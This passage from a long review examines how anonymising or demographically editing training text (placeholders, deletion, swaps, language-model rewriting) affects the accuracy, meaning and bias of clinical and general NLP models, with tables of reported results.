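Lange, Adel and Strötgen (2020) tested the mismatch directly in *Closing the Gap*. They trained a recurrent network to find medical concepts in Spanish clinical texts and replaced personal information with typed placeholders. They chose these as a compromise between a single generic token and realistic fake names, which make the text more varied than the task requires.

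| Training text (2020) | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 89.7 |
| Original | Placeholders | 89.6 |
| Placeholders | Original | 89.6 |
| Placeholders | Placeholders | 90.0 |

The network did best when both texts had placeholders, and slightly worse when only one did. Lange and colleagues conclude that a mismatch lowers accuracy, but a difference of 0.1 points is too small to show this, particularly as they report only the best of three training runs. The experiment is better evidence that typed placeholders can leave accuracy almost unchanged when the hidden words have little to do with the task.

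Large language models face the opposite mismatch when a script edits their prompts, because they learned from ordinary text. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested several edits on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, it scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with typed placeholders and 0.52 with a generic one. (The paper's main table gives 0.70 for the original text as well, so the numbered placeholders may have cost nothing.)

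Numbering the placeholders matters here because each problem mentions about nine different people, places or things. Part of the loss with unnumbered placeholders may come from the scoring. The researchers changed numbered placeholders in the model's answers back into the original names before marking them, but they couldn't do this when several people shared one placeholder. Warning the model that the text had been edited made no consistent difference.

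How much accuracy drops also depends on the question. When GPT-4o mini had to answer from retrieved documents, numbered placeholders lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.32. An edit limited to demographic words would hide far fewer of the facts those questions ask about.

Like deletion, placeholders suit a developer who can run the same script on incoming text. The figures from Adelani and colleagues probably overstate the loss of accuracy in that case. A hospital that publishes a model for others can't be sure those users will edit their notes the same way, so swapping is safer there.

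### Masked identifiers and shuffled words in clinical notes

Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, also trained BERT models on edited text and tested them on unedited text, but found that placeholders did almost no harm. They replaced all identifiers in English clinical text with "XXXX". They also tried two harsher edits, moving words around and replacing words with synonyms from WordNet. The table shows the percentage change in each task's score compared with the best model trained on unedited text.

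| Task (2022) | Identifiers masked | 20% of words moved | 100% of words moved | 20% synonyms | 100% synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status | +1.4 | −5.1 | −5.5 | −4.7 | −8.3 |
| Obesity and related diseases | +0.8 | −1.9 | −5.1 | −3.0 | −9.0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | +1.6 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −2.5 | −8.4 |
| Similarity of two sentences | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.9 | −22.0 |
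| Finding medical entities, 2010 data | −0.3 | −4.3 | −16.9 | −6.0 | −15.8 |
| Finding medical entities, 2018 data | −0.8 | −3.0 | −25.1 | −2.7 | −9.7 |

Masking identifiers made a statistically significant difference in only one task, where it helped. The gain on smoking status looks similar but amounts to one or two of the 104 test documents.

Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues call the second edit "random swap". Their script picks words at random and exchanges their positions within the document. In an invented example, "The patient has asthma and her son has diabetes" could become "The patient has diabetes and her son has asthma". This mixes up who has which disease and, in longer documents, breaks most of the grammar. A demographic swap, such as replacing "her" with "his", leaves every other word in place, so the losses in these columns are not evidence against demographic swaps.

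Synonym replacement is closer to a demographic swap, because both put a new word in place of the old one. But it changes either a fifth or all of the words that carry meaning, and some of the synonyms don't fit the context. When the researchers replaced only symptoms, diseases and drugs with medical synonyms, the largest loss was 2.5%.

The difference from Adelani and colleagues' placeholder results probably comes from the texts and tasks. A flight request contains little besides places, dates and times. A hospital summary runs to more than a thousand tokens, and a patient's name or admission date is hardly relevant to whether they smoke. Masking did more harm when it hid relevant information. Replacing every number with "XX" lowered the score on the 2018 data by 5.1%, because the model had to find drug doses and strengths.

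By this reasoning, masking gendered words should reduce accuracy only slightly when a classifier looks for heart failure, and more when it has to work out which relative has a disease. The clinical datasets already contained made-up names in place of real ones, so the experiment compared placeholders with realistic replacements, not with patients' true details.

### Editing the pretraining text

Vakili and colleagues edited the pretraining text but not the fine-tuning text. They continued pretraining a general Swedish BERT model on 17.9 gigabytes of patient records. In one version of the records, they replaced identifiers with realistic substitutes, and in another they deleted every sentence that contained an identifier. They then fine-tuned each model on six medical tasks. The table gives the F1 scores.

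| Task (2022, Swedish BERT) | No patient records | Original records | Identifiers replaced | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Finding identifiers | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Finding medical entities | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Certainty of diagnoses, per text | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Certainty of diagnoses, per word | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
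| Detecting reactions to drugs | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Both edited versions kept most of the benefit of pretraining on patient records. Removing sentences discarded 19% of the text but never lowered a score by more than 0.012. The loss was largest for finding identifiers, as expected, since the pretraining text contained almost none. Vakili and colleagues report the best of three rounds for each model and give no error margins, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

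They also describe a 2020 comparison by Berg, Henriksson and Dalianis, who edited the training text for the task itself and used simpler models. Realistic replacements harmed accuracy the least, and removing whole sentences harmed it more. Neither study tested deleting single words.

Placeholders in pretraining text can create a mismatch with the text used in later tasks. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) describes a BERT model pretrained on MIMIC-III, a hospital database in which placeholders replace patients' details. The pretraining helped with other clinical tasks but not with two that involved finding identifiers. The notes for those two tasks contained realistic fake names instead of placeholders, which the paper suggests is the reason.

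The paper proposed filling the markers with fake details before pretraining. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, with mixed results. They pretrained several models on MIMIC-III, either with its original markers or with realistic replacements, and then fine-tuned them to find identifiers. Averaged over the types of identifier, F1 for the large RoBERTa model was 98.4 with markers and 98.2 with replacements, while F1 for a multilingual version was 97.7 with markers and 98.0 with replacements. Fine-tuning on realistic names seems to have made up for most of the difference in pretraining text.

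The two kinds of training text did change what the models wrote. When Landes and colleagues hid a doctor's surname and had RoBERTa models predict it, the model trained on text with markers produced an asterisk, which is part of the marker, while the model trained on text with replacements produced "Jones".

### Replacements predicted from the context

A random swap can produce an odd sentence, so Madaan and colleagues used a model to select replacements that fit the context. The model was Longformer, which is related to BERT and can process long documents, and it selected from about 135,000 Wikipedia phrases. For a date in a court judgment, it might suggest another date.

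The researchers tested the edits on coreference resolution in clinical notes. A system trained on the original notes reached an F1 of 0.706, compared with 0.617 for predicted replacements and 0.506 for masked text. The figure for masked text has a margin of 0.136, so the size of its loss is uncertain. The researchers also used an existing coreference system to label the edited notes for training. If that system made more mistakes on masked text, some of the loss came from worse training labels.

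On summaries of court judgments, the differences were too small to tell the methods apart. Scores on a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries were 40.5 for the original text, 39.2 for predicted replacements and 38.9 for masked text, with overlapping confidence intervals. Madaan and colleagues note that summaries often leave out names and dates anyway.

They did not compare their method with random swaps of the same category, but Sadani and Kumar made a similar comparison when they trained a model to find personal information. Its F1 was 0.346 when a small language model wrote the replacements in the training text and 0.506 when a random generator did, although the language model's replacements were more natural. The language model used only 10 different names for 274 mentions, while the generator used 31. For this task, variety in the training text mattered more than naturalness.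 The language model mostly copied names from the examples in its prompt, so a better one might offer both.

Predicted replacements can also restore the associations that the edit was meant to remove, a drawback that privacy tests don't measure. A model that fills a gap with the most likely word may well insert "she" for a nurse and "he" for a surgeon, which would keep the sentence natural.

### Words the detector misses

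A short word list can find almost every pronoun, but finding names, ages and nationalities requires a detector, which will make mistakes. The detector Vakili and colleagues used found 97% of first and last names but only 35% of ages. In Sadani and Kumar's main test, about a quarter of the sensitive items remained in the text after editing, whether the script used placeholders, random values or a language model's suggestions.

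The same number of missed words can leave different amounts of bias, however. Adelani and colleagues give a formula for privacy that helps to show why. If a script replaces each sensitive word with probability p, and picks the word t as the replacement with probability π(t), then seeing t in the edited text multiplies the odds that t was the original word, rather than some particular other word, by

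$$\frac{1-p+p\,\pi(t)}{p\,\pi(t)}$$

A result of 1 means that the visible word gives no information about the original, which happens when the script replaces every word (p = 1). The same reasoning works for groups of words. Suppose a script finds 90% of first names and swaps them for random names, half of them women's. Seeing a woman's name then multiplies the odds that the original was a woman's name by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. If the script instead deletes the names or replaces them with a placeholder, it never inserts a woman's name, so π is zero and the result is infinite, because any woman's name still in the text must be an original.

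Here is the effect on the invented set of 1,000 nurses and 1,000 surgeons if each biography contains one first name and the detector misses 10% of these names at random.

| Training text | Nurses with a woman's name | Surgeons with a woman's name | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 146 | 6.2 |
| Placeholder or deletion | 90 | about 15 | 6.2 |
| Random swap | 540 | about 465 | 1.2 |

Deletion and masking leave few women's names, but these predict nursing as strongly as before. A classifier could learn this association from the 105 or so that remain and apply it to every woman whose name it later sees. The random swap mixes the names it missed with new ones, so the association almost disappears.

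Detectors also flag words they should leave alone. About 15% of the words that Vakili and colleagues' detector labelled as locations were not locations, and more than half of those it labelled as ages were not ages. In a medical question about a patient, Deußer and colleagues' tool replaced "his wife" with "Azalea Kahler" and hid three of the four possible answers behind placeholders.

Errors that bad can ruin a single question, but they seem to have little effect on average accuracy when the detector is good. Lange and colleagues' network scored 90.1 when people marked the words to hide in both the training and test texts, and 90.0 when their detector chose the words.

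## What happens to meaning

A classifier can keep its accuracy even when an edit has made its training text ungrammatical or false. An edit can change who did what, as when deleting "husband" from the residency sentence made the doctor the one looking after the children. It can also remove or falsify a fact that the demographic word conveys, such as the patient's sex in a note about cancer risk. These errors are harder to notice than bad grammar because the sentence may still read well.

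### Deletion can reverse a statement

Privacy scripts sometimes treat drug names as sensitive. Adelani and colleagues give the example "Besides warfarin, the patient is not taking any medication." Deleting the drug name leaves "Besides, the patient is not taking any medication." The word "besides" now means "moreover" instead of "apart from", and a patient on a blood thinner appears to take no medication. The new sentence is grammatical, so a reader has no reason to check the original.

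Deleting demographic words can change a sentence's meaning while leaving it grammatical. In an invented note, "Besides his wife, the patient has no visitors" becomes "Besides, the patient has no visitors", which means that nobody visits. If the doctor had written "Nobody but his wife visits", the result would be "Nobody but visits", which is useless but visibly broken.

Deletion can also remove medical facts. Minot and colleagues found that "hysterectomy" ranks high among the words that distinguish women's notes from men's. Deleting the word removes a clue to the patient's sex, but also the fact that she has had her womb removed, which matters if she later has abdominal pain.

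### Placeholders can merge people

A placeholder would have prevented the warfarin error, because "Besides [DRUG], the patient is not taking any medication" still shows that the patient takes a drug. But a generic placeholder can make a sentence hard to understand. Adelani and colleagues black out the place, time and date in "How about Rick's Café around noon on the 15th?" Only "How about", "around" and "on" remain, so a reader can't tell that someone is proposing a meeting. Typed placeholders, which show the kind of information removed, would make that clear.

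Typed placeholders still don't distinguish between two people or places of the same type. Readers can't tell who sued whom in "[NAME] sued [NAME]" if the rest of the document uses the same placeholder for everyone. Adelani and colleagues' method of replacing names with a fixed example of the same type causes the same problem, turning a flight from Frankfurt Airport to Rome into one "from London to London".

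Numbering names helps keep people distinct, but neutral pronouns can still make it unclear who is meant. The script that Ive and colleagues used on children's notes numbers the names but changes both "he" and "she" to "they". Suppose a note reads "Mother reports that she is anxious but he is not." The edited version would be "Mother reports that they is anxious but they is not", which no longer shows whether the mother or her son is anxious. That is a serious loss for a model meant to predict anxiety in children. Because the script groups similar spellings, it might also treat sisters called Kayla and Kaylee as one person.

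### Swaps can create impossible records

A consistent paired swap usually preserves grammar and roles, but it can produce false statements. "She had a hysterectomy in 2015" becomes "He had a hysterectomy in 2015", which is true of some transgender men but not of this patient.

Researchers often filter out such cases before swapping. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors and language models respond when the patient's sex changes, after excluding any case containing a word from a list of sex-related terms. The filter seems to have removed 41 of 100 cancer cases and 29 of 195 posts from a medical advice forum. The list includes "hysterectomy", but also "ultrasound", "thyroid" and "period", so it probably rejects some cases that a swap would not harm, such as one mentioning "a two-week period". Yet it omits "PSA", the blood test for prostate cancer.

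Filters also can't catch combinations that are possible but unlikely. Suppose that 80 of 100 notes mentioning hypothyroidism are about women. Adding a swapped copy of each note gives 100 notes about women and 100 about men. Each copy describes a plausible patient, but the disease now wrongly appears equally common in both sexes across the collection.

Outside medicine, Xie and colleagues reject a gender-swapped example if it contradicts common knowledge, for instance by changing the gender of a historical figure. They also reject it if the swap changes whom a pronoun refers to or makes the pronoun ambiguous. In "Ann told Bob that she was late", "she" clearly refers to Ann. If a random swap changes "Bob" to "Beth", "she" could refer to either woman.

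### When a demographic word is medical evidence

Whether a demographic word should stay in a medical record depends on why the groups differ. Ive and colleagues distinguish three sources of difference.

| Source of the difference | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Hormones that contribute to breast or prostate cancer | Preserve it |
| Care or note-writing | Patients see different specialists, who write different kinds of notes | Reduce it where possible |
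| Faulty diagnosis | Doctors diagnose depression too often in women | Correct the diagnosis |

Editing a word can't separate these three sources, because the same "she" may reflect all of them. Deleting it might stop a model from learning a difference in note-writing, but it would also hide a real difference in risk. If the diagnoses are wrong, the edit doesn't correct them, just as it didn't correct the mistaken toxicity labels on tweets.

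What the model predicts also matters. Minot and colleagues cite research showing that men are more likely than women with equally severe symptoms to be treated for coronary artery disease, irritable bowel syndrome and neck pain. A model trained to predict treatment could learn to recommend less of it for patients described as "she", so there is a good case for hiding the word. For a model that predicts who has a disease, the patient's sex may be useful evidence. Heart disease is a difficult case because women's risk differs from men's and doctors may also miss it more often in women. The notes alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes to the difference in diagnoses.

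The problem isn't limited to medicine. Moderators face it with asymmetric counterfactuals, where the group named determines whether a remark is an insult.

### Sex and age as a separate input

Even when sex is medically relevant, a hospital could delete or neutralise the gendered words in its notes and give the model the patient's sex and age in separate fields. The model would then not have to infer them from pronouns. The hospital could leave out a field when the task doesn't need it, or change its value to see whether the prediction changes.

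Ive and colleagues controlled for age and sex partly by matching each anxious child with a child of the same sex, born within 30 days, who had no anxiety diagnosis. Sex alone therefore could not predict the diagnosis in their data. This prevents a model from predicting anxiety just because a child is a girl, but it also removes from the data any real difference between girls and boys in how common anxiety is.

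*EQUITRIAGE* gives some idea of what models lose without demographic information. Its emergency cases state the patient's name, age and sex on one line, so the researchers could remove that line without changing the symptoms or vital signs. They also made any remaining pronouns gender-neutral. The table shows how closely each model's urgency ratings matched those of hospital staff, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

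| Model (2026 test) | Full record | Name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.535 | 0.446 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.496 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.458 | 0.417 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.436 | 0.208 |

All five models agreed less with the staff, though Gemini's agreement hardly fell. These figures don't separate the effect of sex from that of age, which is also relevant to urgency. Some of the drop could be an improvement if the staff's ratings were biased. Nemotron's result is especially doubtful. With name and sex removed, the male and female versions of each case should have been identical, yet the model rated 63.5% of the pairs differently, so its answers must vary a great deal from one run to the next.

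Putting demographic information in a separate field doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. When the researchers changed only the gender words and pronouns, DeepSeek's rating changes disadvantaged the woman 1.57 times as often as the man. When they also changed the name, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs of chest-pain cases and the man as less urgent in 10. Still, a separate field makes such misuse easier to detect.

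Recording the patient's sex in a separate field doesn't always preserve enough information. A mother's breast cancer at 40 is important family history, and a script that deletes "mother" leaves it unclear which relative was ill. The hospital would also need a field for the relative.

### How researchers measure preserved meaning

Automatic similarity scores are the easiest check on meaning. BLEU and GLEU count the words and short phrases that two texts share, and METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. These scores can miss a reversal of meaning. The false sentence "Besides, the patient is not taking any medication" shares all eight of its words with the original, while the true sentence "The patient takes only warfarin" shares only three of its five.

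Word mover's distance compares the meanings of two texts instead of their spellings, by measuring how far the words of one must move in embedding space to match the words of the other. It can still miss a swap that makes a text false, because words such as "husband" and "wife" have similar embeddings.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting*, compared these scores with people's ratings of how well rewritten texts kept their original meaning. They rewrote restaurant reviews, politicians' comments and tweets by translating them into French and back, using a translation model with extra training to hide the writer's gender, party or race.

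BLEU's correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. Word mover's distance did better on the reviews and political comments, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.65. On the tweets, its correlations were only 0.13 and 0.38, and GLEU did better, slightly in one case and much better in the other, although the researchers call word mover's distance the clear winner on all three datasets.

Human ratings have weaknesses too. On two of the datasets, agreement between raters was only about 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People are also poor judges of whether a text reveals a trait such as gender or party. When Xu and colleagues asked people to guess these traits from the original texts, they were more than 10 percentage points less accurate than a simple classifier, which could use subtle clues that people tended to overlook, such as "yummy".

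Experts can check whether an edit changes a decision. Gourabathina and colleagues had ten doctors decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Swapping or removing the patient's sex lowered the doctors' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any of these decisions. The average loss for five language models ranged from 2.2 to 15.0 points.

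The doctors' small loss of accuracy may be overstated. The correct answer was the majority vote of the doctors who read the original case, so those doctors were scored partly against their own votes. The edits seem to have kept most of the information the doctors needed, but the test covered only three yes-or-no decisions. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that an unchanged decision doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent.

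Minot and colleagues judge whether notes have kept useful information after deletion by testing how well a classifier can still recognise diseases from them. This test is practical for a hospital with one task in mind, but it only detects the loss of information that the task uses. A classifier that looks for urinary tract infections might score just as well on notes that wrongly say a patient takes no medication.

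### Removing names before computing embeddings

Similarity scores based on whole-text embeddings can also be misleading, because names affect them so strongly. Manchanda and Shivaswamy showed this in 2025 with stories about an injured bird, then tested whether hiding names helps. They wrote ten sets of three short texts. Each set had an original, a text with the same meaning but different names, and a text with a different meaning but the same names. In one set, the original says that the Ganga and Yamuna are two mighty rivers, the second text describes the Yangtze river, and the third describes two sisters called Ganga and Yamuna.

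One test measured how often each of 14 embedding models gave a pair of texts with the same meaning a higher similarity score than a pair with different meanings. Random scores would get this right half the time (0.50). On the original texts, 13 models did worse than that, scoring between 0.07 and 0.36, while Gemini scored 0.71. After a language model deleted the names, all 14 scored between 0.94 and 1.00.

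Replacing names with labels such as CHAR_A and LOC_B worked almost as well as deleting them. Deletion did better for nine models, replacement for three, and two tied. The average was 0.98 for deletion and 0.97 for replacement. With ten pairs of each kind, each model has only 100 comparisons, so this difference amounts to one or two comparisons. Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend deletion partly because the choice of label can affect the embedding.

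This experiment edited text just before a trained model turned it into an embedding, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer deletes names before training. It also wasn't an attempt to hide gender, because the edit left "he" and "she" in place.

Similarity scores can also rise when an edit makes the text ungrammatical. Deleting the river names left "and are two mighty rivers", but one model's similarity score for the two river texts rose from 0.54 to 0.70.

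In a larger test, the researchers took 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had rated for quality and scored each by its similarity to summaries written by people. For 13 of the 14 models, deleting names brought the ranking closer to the human ratings, but the highest correlation was only 0.39. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an edited text has kept its meaning. The researchers did not compare deletion with replacement in this test.

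### Rewriting whole sentences with a language model

A language model can repair grammar while editing and change phrases that no word list covers. In *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, Barker and Kazakov (2025) tested this on 10,000 Disneyland reviews from ten countries. They removed named entities, such as the names of people and places, and then had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rewrite each review in four styles. In the neutral English style, for example, "The park was awesome and we can not wait to go back" became "The park was impressive and we look forward to returning".

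One classifier was trained to predict the reviewer's country and another to predict the star rating. The table shows the accuracy of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Always guessing one of the two most common countries would be right 25% of the time.

| Text (GPT-3.5) | Country | Star rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Named entities removed | 47.5% | 56.4% |
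| Simple English | 39.2% | 57.9% |
| Neutral English | 32.9% | 56.6% |
| British English | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| Formal English | 36.9% | 57.8% |

Neutral rewriting lowered the accuracy of country prediction by 17.6 points, about two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Removing named entities lowered it by only 2.9 points. A second classifier, a recurrent neural network, showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

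Shortening the text may cause part of the effect. The researchers cut the reviews to 100 words and asked ChatGPT for no more than 50 tokens, but they had no version that was only shortened. Simple English had the same limit and lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, so the instruction to remove signs of nationality probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

Accuracy on the main task, predicting star ratings, never fell. But a rating depends mostly on the writer's tone, so a rewrite could leave out which ride broke down or how long the family waited without making the rating harder to predict. Barker and Kazakov also found that the neutral versions were often disjointed or incomplete, so even a language model didn't always preserve grammar. They did not test whether the rewriting made a classifier treat people from different countries more equally.

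Rewriting has two advantages over word edits. It can reduce differences in style, which deletion and swapping mostly leave unchanged, and it can replace a revealing fact with a vaguer true one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer with 18 years of experience, who is probably over 40. Changing "18 years" to "more than 10 years" reveals less about the person's age while keeping most of the meaning. Deleting the phrase hides more about age but also removes the information about experience.

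Simplifying the reviews doesn't remove every clue to whether they are British or American. The word "queue" appeared in about 13% of the original British reviews and 1% of the American ones. In the simplified versions, these figures fell to about 1% and 0.1%, so the word was still about ten times as common in British reviews.

A trait that runs through the whole text is harder to hide. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to remove all signs of whether 2,000 Amazon reviews were positive or negative. A classifier's accuracy at detecting whether a review was positive or negative fell only from 88.5% to 75.7%, and it identified the type of product as well as before. Erasing the information from the text's embedding worked much better, lowering accuracy to 52.4% without affecting how well the classifier identified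 product type.

Three people who edited 152 of the reviews by hand did no better than GPT-4. The classifier was right 80.0% of the time about sentiment and 84.2% about product type, but both figures are very uncertain because it had so few reviews to learn from. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues expect names and addresses to be easier to remove because they appear in specific places. Gender in a biography is probably somewhere in between, because some of it is in pronouns and some is spread through the description of the person's work and family.

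Rewriting may also introduce new bias. Putting every review into British English makes the reviewers harder to tell apart, but treats one group's way of writing as the standard and changes other people's wording more. A classifier trained on such text might work less well on unedited reviews from outside Britain. The language model may also handle some dialects better than others, which was one reason Zhou and colleagues warned against using GPT-3 to relabel tweets in African American English.

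A language model can add information as well as remove it. In Barker and Kazakov's experiment, the formal rewrites brought back hints of Paris after the script had deleted the city's name. Such a hint might be a correct guess from the context, or it might be wrong. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites biased phrases in neutral language, and it includes a hallucination rate among its measures of quality. Word-overlap scores would be a poor substitute, because a rewrite can copy nearly every word of the original and still add a false detail.

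## Whether editing the corpus changes large language models

A biography classifier has one task, so a developer can check whether an edit has kept the information that task needs. People use a general language model for many tasks, such as writing letters, explaining history and answering medical questions, and an edit that is harmless for one can make the model worse at another.

The model also has to learn about demographic groups. If it were trained on text without the word "Muslim", it could not explain Ramadan or recognise an insult aimed at Muslims. Users will also type these words, and a script can't simply remove them from every prompt. If "What does Islam teach about debt?" becomes "What does [RELIGION] teach about debt?", the user won't get a useful answer.

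These requirements favour swapping, which keeps words for every group in the text. But a language model also learns facts from its corpus, and a swap can turn a true statement into a false one.

### A language model pretrained on rewritten text

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) first had 524 crowdworkers rewrite passages to change the gender, race or age of someone in them. Over five months, this produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, about 15% changed race and about 15% changed age. One rewrite changed Queen Victoria, an unmarried young woman who had to live with her mother, to King Victor, an unmarried young man who had to live with his mother.

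The researchers used the pairs to train a rewriting model with 406 million parameters. Given a passage, a word to change and a target group, the model changes that word and other words that refer to the same person. When a rule-based program changed the gender in "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", it produced "him friends cheek", while the trained model correctly wrote "his". The trained model's rewrites were also closer to human ones, with a BLEU score of 86.7 compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based programs.

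Qian and colleagues then applied the model to the text used to pretrain RoBERTa. They divided the text into chunks of 256 tokens, picked one demographic word in each chunk and a new group at random, and replaced the chunk with the model's rewrite. They pretrained a model called FairBERTa on the result, once with 16 gigabytes of text and once with 160.

The published procedure always changes the person's group to a different one. Suppose 100 chunks of text each mention one person, 70 of them men and 30 women. Rewriting the gender would leave, on average, 15 men, 35 women and 50 people who are non-binary or whose gender is unstated. Real chunks often mention several people and the model rewrites only one of them, so the actual shift would be smaller.

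The table compares FairBERTa with RoBERTa on three tests. The HolisticBias score is the percentage of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently when the rest of the sentence is the same. The association test score is the percentage of tests that find a significant link between groups and other concepts. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal. Lower is better for the other two scores.

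| Test (2022) | RoBERTa → FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa → FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 → 19.9 | 40.6 → 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 → 51.9 | 55.0 → 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 → 23.8 | 28.4 → 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 → 55.0 | 53.9 → 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 → 38.9 | 36.4 → 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 → 63.2 | 66.7 → 63.2 |
| Association tests | 53.5 → 40.0 | 60.0 → 36.7 |

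FairBERTa did better in ten of the fourteen comparisons and worse in three. All the gender results improved, but the results for race and age were mixed. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

Some of these differences could be due to chance. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their random training seed. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and scores for a single type of bias could vary far more, so FairBERTa's 0.4-point improvement on gender with 16 gigabytes is negligible. The comparison at 160 gigabytes is also less controlled, because another team trained its RoBERTa model.

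The rewriting did not reduce performance on other tasks. Across six standard language-understanding tasks, FairBERTa averaged 83.3 when trained on 16 gigabytes of text and 84.7 when trained on 160, while RoBERTa averaged 83.3 and 84.3. *Pythia* (2023) reports a similar result for models that generate text. Swapping gendered pronouns in their training data caused no major drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

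Qian and colleagues also rewrote the fine-tuning text and measured how often a classifier's prediction changed when they rewrote its input. These are the averages over five tasks.

| Text rewritten (2022) | 16 GB | 160 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| Pretraining text only | 4.25% | 3.57% |
| Fine-tuning text only | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Both | 3.39% | 3.19% |

Rewriting only the fine-tuning text takes far less computation than rewriting only the pretraining text, and it worked slightly better. With 160 gigabytes of pretraining text, rewriting both added almost nothing. The same model rewrote the training text and the test text, so the test favours classifiers trained on that model's rewrites. The test is also weak evidence about general models that people use without fine-tuning them for one task.

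A model that answers questions about history could learn false facts from counterfactual passages like the one about King Victor. Qian and colleagues accept such passages for research, but they warn against using the method where facts about real people matter, such as in detecting misinformation. They suggest that a future version could recognise well-known people and leave them unchanged.

### How well a 2025 pipeline cleaned its data

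In a December 2025 study, Görge and colleagues tried to avoid such errors with a four-step pipeline. They tested it on Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia that resembles the text used to train language models.

To build the word lists, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate 300 words for each group in each of 15 runs. Removing duplicates left 1,154 female and 1,358 male terms. The researchers kept the terms that occurred most often in the text, and a human reviewer then reduced these to 142 pairs. The reviewer removed "manager" and "manageress", the pair that had caused trouble in older swapping scripts. The lists for religion and age were harder to build. GPT-4.1 had listed "European" as a word for Christians, and only 19 words clearly meant middle-aged, compared with 83 for young.

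**Representation score.** The pipeline counts each group's words and measures how far their shares are from an even split. With M groups, where group i has a share pᵢ of the words, the score is

$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|p_i - \frac{1}{M}\right|$$

Small Heap has 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, or 71.6% and 28.4%. Each share is 21.6 points from an even split, so the score is 0.216. The highest possible score is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five, so scores for gender and religion aren't directly comparable. (The paper gives the maximum as 1/M, but its own score of 0.41 for five religions is above that.)

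For gender, the score hardly changed once the list included the 30 most frequent words for each group. A short list is therefore enough to measure the imbalance, though a longer one matches more sentences to edit. The score also treats an even split as the goal, which is questionable for religion. English text mentions Christianity more often than Buddhism partly for historical reasons.

The stereotype filter uses one language model to flag sentences that may contain a stereotype and a larger one to identify features such as how broadly each sentence generalises. It combines these features into a score and drops the highest-scoring sentences. On 134 sentences that people had labelled, the filter was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for flagging alone. In the full text, it removed 13,452 of about 510,000 sentences with gendered words, or 2.6%.

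A simple version of swapping replaces words for the more common group with words for a less common one in half of the eligible sentences. The context-aware version skips sentences that seem political or historical and changes only as many of the rest as needed to balance the groups. A language model chooses most of the new words and then checks whether the sentence is still grammatical and plausible.

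One person judged 100 sentences from each version.

| Category (2025) | Simple swap: drop in score | Simple swap: correct | Context-aware: drop in score | Context-aware: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 44% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| Age | 85% | 23% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | 47% | 6% | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the context-aware version was better on both measures. For age and religion, it made fewer errors than the simple swap, mainly because it made few changes and the reviewer counted a sensible decision to leave a sentence alone as correct. But more than half of its decisions about religion were still wrong. Görge and colleagues explain that writers use "he" and "she" all the time but seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the topic. For example, a sentence about a priest saying Mass can't easily be changed into one about an imam.

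### What the cleaned data did to language models

The researchers then fine-tuned three language models on the text edited for gender: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The experiment tests whether edited text can correct a model after pretraining, not whether pretraining on it would have prevented the bias.

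They also fine-tuned each model on unedited text, a control that many earlier studies had left out. They fine-tuned a third version on Small Heap Neutral, a corpus in which other researchers had replaced gendered words with neutral ones such as "they".

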